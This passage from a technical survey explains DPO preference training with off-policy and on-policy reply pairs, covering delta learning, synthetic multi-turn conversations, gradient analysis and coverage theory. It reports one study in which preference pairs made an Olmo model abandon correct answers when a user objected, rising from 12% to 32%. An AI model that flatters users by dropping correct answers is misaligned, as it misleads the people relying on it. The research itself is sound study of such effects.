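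The first test counted the bold headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with a three-heading answer chosen over a two-heading answer raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When the two-heading answer was chosen instead, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it stayed almost unchanged at 6.1.

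The DPO formula shows why this happens. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen reply and model $R$ every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then $\log\,[p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)]$, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO gives

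$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training shifts the policy from its own habits in the direction in which $C$ differs from $R$. Suppose a good email to a landlord includes the tenant's address, which $C$ includes 60% of the time and $R$ 30%. A policy that already includes it 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the emails and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies those odds by $(0.6/0.3)/(0.4/0.7) = 3.5$, which raises them to 14 to 1, or 93%. Fine-tuning on $C$'s emails would instead lower the policy's rate towards 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier would be $3.5^{10}$, about 276,000. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches this solution, but the 81 headings show how far the policy can overshoot.

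Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. There a model is a direction $\theta$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. Preferring a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves the student, on average, along

$$\frac{\theta_C}{\lVert\theta_C\rVert} - \frac{\theta_R}{\lVert\theta_R\rVert}.$$

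Since $\theta_C$ is closer to $\theta^*$, this difference always points partly towards $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which do harm if they align with the student's own. Random errors rarely align in many dimensions because they are nearly orthogonal. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once the dimension $d$ exceeds 2,000. The assumption that errors are random is weak, however, because language models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes.

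### Matching a much more expensive dataset

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For preference training, its developers had built pairs from the replies of large models, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the roughly 265,000 prompts, replaced both replies in each pair with the output of small models, and labeled the larger model's reply as the preferred one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, none of which tests a conversation.

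| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen replies | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

The 3B and 1.5B Qwen models both produced gains, although the 3B model is about as good as the policy it helped to train and the 1.5B model is far worse. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and using them instead gave a score of 62.9. The best pair of models also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, while the preference data designed for that model raised it to 54.8.

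### When the difference teaches the wrong thing

The two models must differ enough in reply quality for training on their pairs to work well. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. When the chosen model was much weaker than the policy, the gain was smaller than the gap would predict. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than before training. The chosen and rejected replies both became less likely during those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning replies much better than its own.

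The stronger model also has to be better at the specific skill being taught. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B model, and after training on pairs of their replies, Tülu's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

A flaw can pass to the policy even if no training example shows it. The preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, includes 125,000 pairs in which a reply from Qwen 3 32B is chosen over one from Qwen 3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions, had the user object to correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. For the 7B Olmo model, preference training raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training only on the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and reversing their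 labels gave 0.6%. The 32B model gives in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model, so giving in is one of the differences between the chosen and rejected models. Yet only 11 examples in the whole dataset have a user correcting a fact, and none shows the assistant wrongly giving in. Single-turn benchmarks would miss this failure because it appears only when the user replies.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a general form of the problem. If a feature appears in a share $p_C$ of chosen replies and $p_R$ of rejected ones, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

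$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_C - p_R\rvert.$$

The tenant's address would predict the chosen reply 65% of the time, but so would any irrelevant habit with the same frequencies, such as using bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't fix this. On mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting features separated chosen from rejected replies with a score of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

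Curci and colleagues also found that models trained on such pairs performed worse. Across five pairings, Gemma 2 2B gained an average of 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 from a dataset that used the same prompts, replies from many models and a judge. OLMo 2 1B lost 0.1 points with the pairs and gained 4.8 with that dataset. Using nine models to write the replies, still without a judge, raised Gemma's gain to 2.0 and helped three of the four policies tested.

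These results are hard to reconcile with the Tülu experiment. Reply length may partly explain the difference. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen reply was longer more than 80% of the time, while in Geng and colleagues' best dataset the chosen replies were slightly shorter on average. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo pairs had balanced lengths and also did badly. The experiments also differed in their policies, teacher models and exact loss. Using several teachers looks safer and takes little extra effort. *Olmo 3* also limits the length gap between the two replies to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs.

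A gain after training doesn't prove that the labels were right. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared size-based labels with known answers. On mathematics pairs where exactly one reply was correct, the labels favored it only about two-thirds of the time, yet training on those datasets improved Qwen3-8B. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of right and wrong solutions, including deliberately choosing wrong over right. Every combination raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and right over wrong did best. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer.

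Bad results can also come from the training setup rather than the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The model lost accuracy after DPO on one of Olmo 3's datasets of 32B-over-0.6B pairs. The problem went away when the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks.

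### Stacking a conversation in front of a prompt

In dialogue, a preference pair also needs a history. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, build one backwards from a single prompt, such as "Write an email to my landlord about a broken boiler":

1. GPT-4.1 writes other user messages from the prompt alone. Some are paraphrases ("Draft a note telling my landlord the heating has failed"), which stand in for a user who disliked the first answer and tried again. Others are related questions ("How soon does a landlord have to fix a boiler?").
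2. The developer stacks one to seven of these messages in front of the original prompt, with a model's answer after each.
3. A stronger and a weaker model both answer the original prompt, which is now the last turn. GPT-4.1's reply is chosen over GPT-3.5 Turbo's, or Qwen 3 32B's over Qwen 3 0.6B's.

Because the original prompt stays at the end, a developer who already has a preference pair for it can reuse the pair. Writing the user messages independently removes the need to simulate a user and stops the conversation from drifting. But the user never reacts to what the assistant writes, because GPT-4.1 writes the user's messages without the assistant's replies in its input. A request such as "Shorter and less angry", which responds to a draft, therefore cannot appear.

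The alternative is self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and responds to each assistant reply. Graf and colleagues have the simulated user change an earlier instruction, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant said. When another model plays the assistant, these user turns respond to that model's replies rather than the policy's. *Olmo 3* uses both methods, with 5,000 pairs from each.

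### What 20,000 synthetic conversations added

To measure the effect, Graf and colleagues built a benchmark by putting up to seven related exchanges before each AlpacaEval instruction. Each instruction makes sense on its own, so GPT-4.1 can judge an answer given in conversation against an answer to the instruction alone. The absolute score is the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers. The self-comparison score is the win rate against the model's own single-turn answers, so a score below 50% means the history makes its answers worse. Even GPT-5 Chat scores only 40.2% on self-comparison.

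All the runs below start from the supervised version of Olmo 3 7B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge. Both are single-turn.

| Training | Absolute | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 stacked conversations | 24.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 20.7 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
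| SFT, 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 22.2 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, no multi-turn pairs | 37.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, 10,000 stacked added | 39.1 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, 10,000 stacked and self-talk added | 38.7 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO, 20,000 stacked and self-talk added | 43.4 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Adding 20,000 conversations to the DPO data raised the self-comparison score by 9.2 points and the absolute score by 6.0, with no loss on the single-turn tests. Supervised training also improved the model's conversation, but lowered its scores by 4.6 to 8.5 points on IFEval and 3.5 to 5.3 on MMLU. Graf and colleagues suggest that supervised training depends more than DPO on the quality of the copied replies. The DPO runs also mixed the new pairs into Olmo's much larger preference dataset, which may have protected the model's other skills.

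Part of the improvement comes simply from more chat data. When Graf and colleagues cut the 10,000 mixed conversations down to one user turn each, DPO still raised the self-comparison score from 35.0 to 38.9, about two-thirds of the gain from the full conversations. The absolute score was 38.6 with one turn and 38.7 with all of them. Each result comes from a single evaluation run, so small differences are unreliable. The jump with 20,000 conversations is more convincing, but that run has no one-turn version for comparison.

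The experiment supports adding off-policy multi-turn pairs to a mostly single-turn dataset, but it doesn't show whether they work better than on-policy pairs, because no run used replies sampled from Olmo. A fair comparison would keep the 20,000 histories and have Olmo write both final replies. A further run would have Olmo write the earlier assistant turns too. In the benchmark, GPT-4 wrote the assistant's side of every test history, so the scores measure how well Olmo continues another model's conversation rather than its own. Replacing those turns with GPT-3.5 Turbo's hardly changed the results.

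### Spoiling one side of the conversation

In these pairs, as in most preference datasets, the two conversations differ only in the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that reward models need pairs that differ over several turns in order to judge qualities such as consistency. They cut an existing conversation at a random turn and make two copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues each copy for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the chosen copy, the assistant answers the user's requests. In the rejected copy, it is told at every turn to invent a related but different request and answer that one well, so a user who asks for an email to a landlord might get a well-written email to a plumber. The invented requests are left out of the transcript.

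The simulated user responds to each copy separately, so the histories soon diverge. A reward model can still compare the conversations because it scores each one as a whole, but the single-reply DPO loss requires both replies to follow the same history.

Li and colleagues trained two reward models from Gemma 2 9B for the same number of steps, one on 73,000 ordinary pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 31,000 MUSIC pairs. In the main test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and a reward model picked one to continue the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model to be better, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, adding the MUSIC pairs raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning. The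 main test is somewhat circular because Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the training pairs and simulated the user.

Deliberately spoiled replies may also teach a shortcut. Every rejected reply in MUSIC fails in the same way, by answering a different request. If 95% of rejected replies and 5% of chosen ones don't answer the user's request, checking for that alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A reward model could learn this check without learning to detect a contradiction or a forgotten instruction. It could even ignore the assistant's replies and look for users who repeat themselves, as people do when they get the wrong answer. The main test offers some reassurance because its candidates were ordinary samples, but Li and colleagues did not test which flaws the model detects.

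Very weak models can cause a similar problem by accident. In Geng and colleagues' data, rejected replies from the 0.5B Qwen model averaged 1,318 tokens, against 777 for the chosen ones, possibly because the small model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. An 8B policy that seldom repeats itself like this gains little from learning not to. It would learn more from a rejected email containing a mistake it is likely to make, such as the wrong date for the boiler's failure.

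## What training does with replies the model would not write

The effects of training a policy on an email it would almost never write are easiest to follow when the conversation history is fixed. Suppose the user has just asked for the email to the landlord, and all that varies is who wrote the two candidate emails.

### Two pushes with one weight

Let $m$ be the margin, $\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and disappear from the gradient of the margin:

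$$\nabla m = \beta\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Multiplying the two gives the DPO gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the upward push on the chosen reply and the downward push on the rejected one have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which starts at $\beta/2$. The weight depends on how far the two replies' log-probabilities have moved from their values under the reference model, not on how likely the replies are. At the start of training, an email with a log-probability of -200 gets the same weight as one with -30.

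Equal pushes don't produce equal movements, because the same parameters generate both replies. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the chosen reply by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen reply, and the second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the two emails have similar wording, $g_w\cdot g_l$ is usually positive. When $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the chosen reply becomes less likely. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$.

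Unlikely text tends to have large gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$. This is 0.05 for a token the policy would choose 95% of the time and 0.98 for one it would choose 2% of the time. A rejected email full of unlikely tokens can therefore have a large $g_l$, and lowering the email's probability can have large side effects on other replies.

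### The same loss with a less likely chosen reply

In the earlier worked example, $\beta$ was 0.1, and the reference model gave the chosen email a log-probability of -60 and the rejected one -50. Training moved them to -58 and -56, for a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371. Suppose that the chosen email instead falls to -62 and the rejected one to -60. Then

$$\text{margin} = 0.1\times\big[(-62+60)-(-60+50)\big] = 0.1\times\big[-2+10\big] = 0.8.$$

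The DPO loss is again 0.371 and the gradient weight is the same, even though the chosen email is now only 14% as likely as it was before training ($e^{-2}$). In the first version, it became 7.4 times as likely ($e^{2}$).

The fall in log-probability matters mainly because the parameters that generate one email also generate many similar ones, which probably become less likely too. It hardly matters for the two exact emails, because a log-probability of -60 is a probability of about $10^{-26}$, and the policy was never going to produce that exact text.

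### Where the lost probability goes

Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, any probability these emails lose goes to other replies. The loss has no term for them, so it does not control which ones gain. The probability could go to a better email or to a worse one, such as a complaint that names the wrong appliance.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe this dispersion as the last of three linked effects. The rejected reply's probability drops sharply, training turns into little more than suppressing it, and probability spreads to replies outside the dataset. Their argument looks at how the loss changes with the probabilities themselves:

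$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

The loss pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected reply down with equal weight when its derivatives are taken with respect to log-probabilities. Derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves have an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta$, which makes the two pushes look more unequal than they are. As the rejected reply's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that reply grows without limit (for $\beta<1$), while the derivative for the chosen reply goes to zero. Yan and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both replies.

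The fall in the chosen reply's probability depends on shared parameters. If a policy stored a separate score for every reply, a DPO step would raise the chosen reply's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest alone, so the chosen reply's probability would always rise. For example, if the chosen and rejected replies each have a probability of 10% and all others together have 80%, moving the two scores by 1 each gives 24.5%, 3.3% and 72.2%. A neural network computes every reply's probability from the same parameters, so lowering one reply's probability can also lower that of a similar reply.

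Yan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten possible replies, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen replies first became more likely and later less likely, as probability moved to the two unseen replies. Each reply in the pairs started at a probability of 12% to imitate on-policy data, or 2% to imitate off-policy data. When both replies were on-policy, the best reply peaked at about 60% and little probability moved to the unseen replies. A rejected reply that starts at a higher probability takes longer to reach the point where this shift begins. However, this network was trained on the same data for up to 2,000 passes, while DPO on real models usually makes one or a few.

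They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For the on-policy replies, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy replies, the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones came from a smaller Qwen model. The table shows the average log-probability per token before and after DPO for the 33B model. The scores are the percentage of answers that earned full marks, averaged over two tests.

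| Chosen and rejected replies | Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Score, 33B | Score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 44.5 | 32.2 |
| Baichuan over Baichuan | -0.360 → -0.363 | -0.363 → -0.367 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Dataset over Baichuan | -1.431 → -1.273 | -0.353 → -0.425 | 44.2 | 32.9 |
| Baichuan over Qwen | -0.346 → -0.344 | -1.120 → -1.433 | 44.5 | 28.3 |
| Dataset over Qwen | -1.284 → -1.227 | -1.145 → -1.223 | 46.6 | 26.8 |

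Pairs written entirely by Baichuan gave the best scores for both the 13B and 33B models. In both models, they were also the only kind of pair for which the chosen reply became less likely. A drop in the chosen reply's likelihood is therefore not a reliable sign of bad data.

Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy pairs to the rejected reply, whose likelihood fell most slowly in each model's best run. The other runs fit this explanation poorly. Among the 13B model's three remaining runs, the one in which that likelihood fell fastest scored highest. The data sources also differed in quality and style, which may account for some of the advantage. The log-probabilities were measured only for replies in the training pairs, so the evidence that probability disperses to unseen replies comes mainly from the small network.

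The 13B results are further complicated because that model trained on the 33B model's solutions. It gave them an average log-probability of about -0.92 per token, or 40%, compared with 70% for the 33B model itself. Replies can therefore be noticeably off-policy even when they come from another model in the same family.

### How unlikely off-policy replies are

The 33B model assigned the dataset's solutions an average log-probability of -1.43 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 24%, when they were the chosen replies and its own solutions were the rejected ones. Over a 100-token solution, the total log-probability is about 107 lower than for the model's own writing.

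Sun and colleagues, in their study of when on-policy data helps DPO, measured how often a model gives its own replies a higher probability than replies from elsewhere. For each of 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled two replies from the model and compared each with two off-policy replies from the dataset. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 before the study's preference training, after a round on off-policy pairs, and after a round on on-policy pairs. Across these nine starting models for further training, the model's own reply was more likely in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. The range was 87.0% to 91.1% for the three models that had not yet had any of the study's training.

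The sampling settings probably widened the gap. On-policy replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from only the most likely tokens at each step, which made them more predictable than ordinary samples. Still, for the untrained models, the off-policy reply was more likely in roughly a tenth of comparisons, so a reply from another author is sometimes one the policy would write.

Training on off-policy pairs did not consistently make off-policy replies more natural to the model. After one round, on-policy replies won a larger share of comparisons for Llama (up from 91.1% to 94.0%) and Zephyr (up from 88.8% to 89.6%), but a smaller share for Phi-2 (down from 87.0% to 84.3%).

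### Do the gradients vanish?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, a method for reducing false statements by models that answer questions about images, claim that gradients vanish when the chosen reply is strictly off-policy. They count a reply as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. The argument concerns the chosen reply's implicit reward, $\beta\,\Delta(y_w)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that reply and the reference model's. As the reference model's probability approaches zero, they argue, this reward becomes infinite, so the margin becomes infinite and the gradient weight falls to zero.

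DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both give a reply the same probability at first, whereas the argument shrinks the reference model's probability and holds the policy's fixed. The ratio at the start is 1, the implicit reward is 0, and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, however unlikely the reply is. An email with a log-probability of -500 therefore gets the same weight as a likely one, and its unlikely tokens tend to give it a large gradient. The Baichuan results are consistent with this, since the dataset's solutions gained far more likelihood as chosen replies in the 33B model than the model's own solutions did.

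The claim is partly correct. If the reference model gave a reply a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy would too, because it only scales the reference model's probabilities up or down. Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so this is a limiting case. Zhang and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty becomes infinite also requires a probability of zero. Raising the email from a log-probability of -500 to a probability of 1% would add about 5 to the KL divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, that subtracts half a unit of reward, which a sufficiently good reply could offset.

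A more practical problem is that the gradient can fade before the policy is likely to write the reply, so DPO can teach a policy to rank an off-policy reply highly without teaching it to produce one. Suppose training raises the email's log-probability from -500 to -450 and leaves the rejected reply's unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin $m$ is 5, and $\sigma(-m)$, which scales the gradient, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067. The email is now $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely as before, but the policy will still practically never write it.

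The threshold in the definition is useful because it depends on the reply's probability rather than on who wrote it. It would need to allow for length, though, because a 100-token reply has a probability of only about $10^{-16}$ even if the model gives each token a probability of 70%.

### Coverage and why fresh samples help

Coverage describes how well the training data represent the replies a good policy would produce. The simplest measure is the largest ratio between a reply's probability under the target policy and its probability under the data source. A smaller ratio means better coverage. If the target policy produces some kind of email 50 times as often as the data source does, the largest ratio is at least 50.

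*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses a weaker requirement. Some replies can be missing from the data, but every policy under consideration must have an average squared error on the target policy's replies that is at most $C$ times its average squared error on the data. The error is the difference between the policy's log-probability and the target policy's, after subtracting each one's average over the data. The paper's bound on how far the trained policy ends up from the target grows with $C$. Without such a condition, a policy could rank every training pair correctly and still favor kinds of bad replies that are absent from the data.

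*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes during training. Suppose a good email asks the landlord for a repair date. The target policy asks for one in half of its emails, but the starting policy does so in only 1%. A comparison is directly informative about this habit only when one email asks for a date and the other doesn't. Two samples from the starting policy differ in this way about 2% of the time ($2\times0.01\times0.99$), so 1,000 pairs contain about 20 useful comparisons.

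If training on those pairs raises the habit to 10% of replies, the next 1,000 fresh pairs contain about 180 useful comparisons. At 30%, they contain 420. A developer who keeps reusing the first batch still has the original 20. Kim and colleagues measure coverage using the variance of reply features, which is $p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no habit. Coverage improves from about 25 at the start to 2.8 at 10% and 1.2 at 30%, where lower is better.

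Their proof treats each prompt as a separate problem drawn from a fixed distribution, so it leaves out any change in conversation histories. It also makes these assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the judge's labels are draws from it.
- Every policy has the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\phi$ is a fixed list of features. The target policy has this form too.
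- The target policy's replies vary in every feature that training has to learn.
- Coverage worsens in a sufficiently regular way as the policy gets further from the target.

Let $R$ limit how far the starting parameters can be from the target, $C$ be the worst coverage within that distance, and $\varepsilon$ be the error the developer will accept. If every pair comes from the starting policy, the number needed in the worst case is of the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. On-policy DPO, which samples a new batch after each update, needs about

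$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $R=10$, $C=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a million pairs compared with about 46,000, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the limit set by label noise. Kim and colleagues suggest larger batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining errors are small and hard to detect.

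Each batch of fresh samples still needs roughly $C$ pairs. If the starting policy never asks for a repair date, none of its samples will include that question, so comparing them cannot reveal that asking is better.

The theorem also compares fresh samples with old samples from the starting policy, not with replies by other authors. For a dataset from elsewhere, $C$ would have to describe that dataset's coverage. Replies from a stronger model that asks for a date in half of its emails would cover this habit almost perfectly from the first batch. Off-policy data can therefore have better coverage than the policy's own samples, and experiments comparing the two do not always favor on-policy replies.

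The experiments fit the theory but do not test its mechanism directly, because they measure reply quality rather than coverage. In the first, a small Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts using labels from a larger Pythia reward model. Its win rate kept rising over five rounds with fresh samples. The baseline, which made five passes over the first round's samples, leveled off early and then got worse. Kim and colleagues call this baseline off-policy, even though the starting model wrote all of its data.

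In the second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%, which was better than one round of on-policy DPO but worse than two.

### Repairs that keep off-policy data

Sampling replies during training takes computing time, and every new pair needs a label. Several methods try to get more from existing pairs instead.

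**Reweighting.** Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Their loss multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight for each reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, so $w$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The weights change with the policy, but the gradient does not pass through them.

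In the worked example, suppose both emails have 40 tokens. The chosen email has an average log-probability of -1.5 per token, which gives a weight of 0.22, and the rejected one averages -1.25, which gives 0.29. The pair's weight is the product, about 0.064. If the policy had written both replies itself and each averaged -0.4 per token, the pair would have a weight of 0.45 and count seven times as much. If the weights were the full probabilities of the replies, the second pair would count more than $10^{33}$ times as much, and a few pairs would dominate training. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but it means WPO only loosely approximates on-policy sampling.

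The simple weight also penalizes prompts with many good answers. If ten next words are equally likely, even a typical choice has a probability of only 0.1. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that point. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. In the example it is also 0.1, so the corrected weight is 1, as it would be for any number of equally likely words.

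Trained on UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, a Mistral model reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. When WPO was run without the correction, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. WPO needs no new samples or labels, and it uses probabilities that the policy already computes.

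Using only the weight on the rejected reply worked about as well as using both weights, while using only the weight on the chosen reply was worse than plain DPO in most settings. One plausible reason is that suppressing a mistake the policy never makes achieves little, whereas an unlikely chosen reply may contain a habit the policy lacks. For example, if the policy seldom asks for a repair date, the weight on the chosen reply can reduce the influence of emails that ask for one.

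WPO cannot add replies that the dataset lacks, and Zhou and colleagues found that it did not fully close the gap with on-policy training. Llama also scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with WPO (72.0%) than with DPO (74.7%). The drop was larger, from 75.1% to 66.7%, when the training data mixed the model's own replies with GPT-4's.

Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, tries to protect the chosen reply by using a separate $\beta$ for each reply. A smaller value for the rejected reply reduces the reward for pushing it down. With 0.1 for the chosen email and 0.08 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.68 if the chosen email rises to -58 and 0.60 if it falls to -62, so the loss now favors the first outcome. The measured gains were small. The 33B model's share of full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on one mathematics test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on the other. The $\beta$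 for rejected replies also needs tuning for each task, and making it too small hurt performance at writing poems.

Yan and colleagues also consider adding a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. This term keeps raising the probability of the chosen reply after the DPO weight has faded, so it addresses cases where the policy ranks a reply highly but doesn't write it. However, it also trains the policy to copy the reply's flaws. The term would therefore be a poor choice for pairs like those of Geng and colleagues, in which the chosen reply was often no better than the policy's own.

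**Learning the size of the preference.** Reward distillation replaces the label with a target for the margin. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\big(m-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the score from a reward model. Training then stops widening the margin once it matches the difference in reward. This removes the randomness of individual labels, but it requires a reward model and passes on that model's errors. It also leaves the ambiguity in the worked example: if the reward difference is 0.8, both outcomes have a loss of zero. In the Llama experiment of Kim and colleagues, a related version reached 36.5% on fixed data, below DPO's 41.3%, and 44.0% with fresh samples.

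Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch of replies from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed before training to cover every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a calculation over the possible replies to every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended text. They did not include this method in their experiments.

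In multi-turn conversations, WPO's weights would account for only part of the mismatch, and Zhou and colleagues did not train it on preference data designed for such conversations. Each weight depends on how likely the policy is to write a reply given the history, but not on how likely it is to reach that history. If the policy could easily have written both versions of the third landlord email, the pair gets a high weight even when the policy would never have written the two drafts before it.

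## When off-policy replies match or beat on-policy ones

In 2024, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues concluded that preference training generally works better on a policy's own samples, and Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training suggested the same. But Li and Khashabi noticed that the gap Tang and colleagues measured was smallest on general chat requests. In later experiments that kept the training method fixed and changed only the source of the replies, off-policy replies sometimes did as well as on-policy ones or better. Most of these experiments scored models on single-turn prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence about long dialogues.

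### Reasoning and open-ended requests

Li and Khashabi trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One copy learned from the dataset's replies, which came from 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. The other learned from replies that the starting model wrote. The same reward model labeled both sets of pairs.

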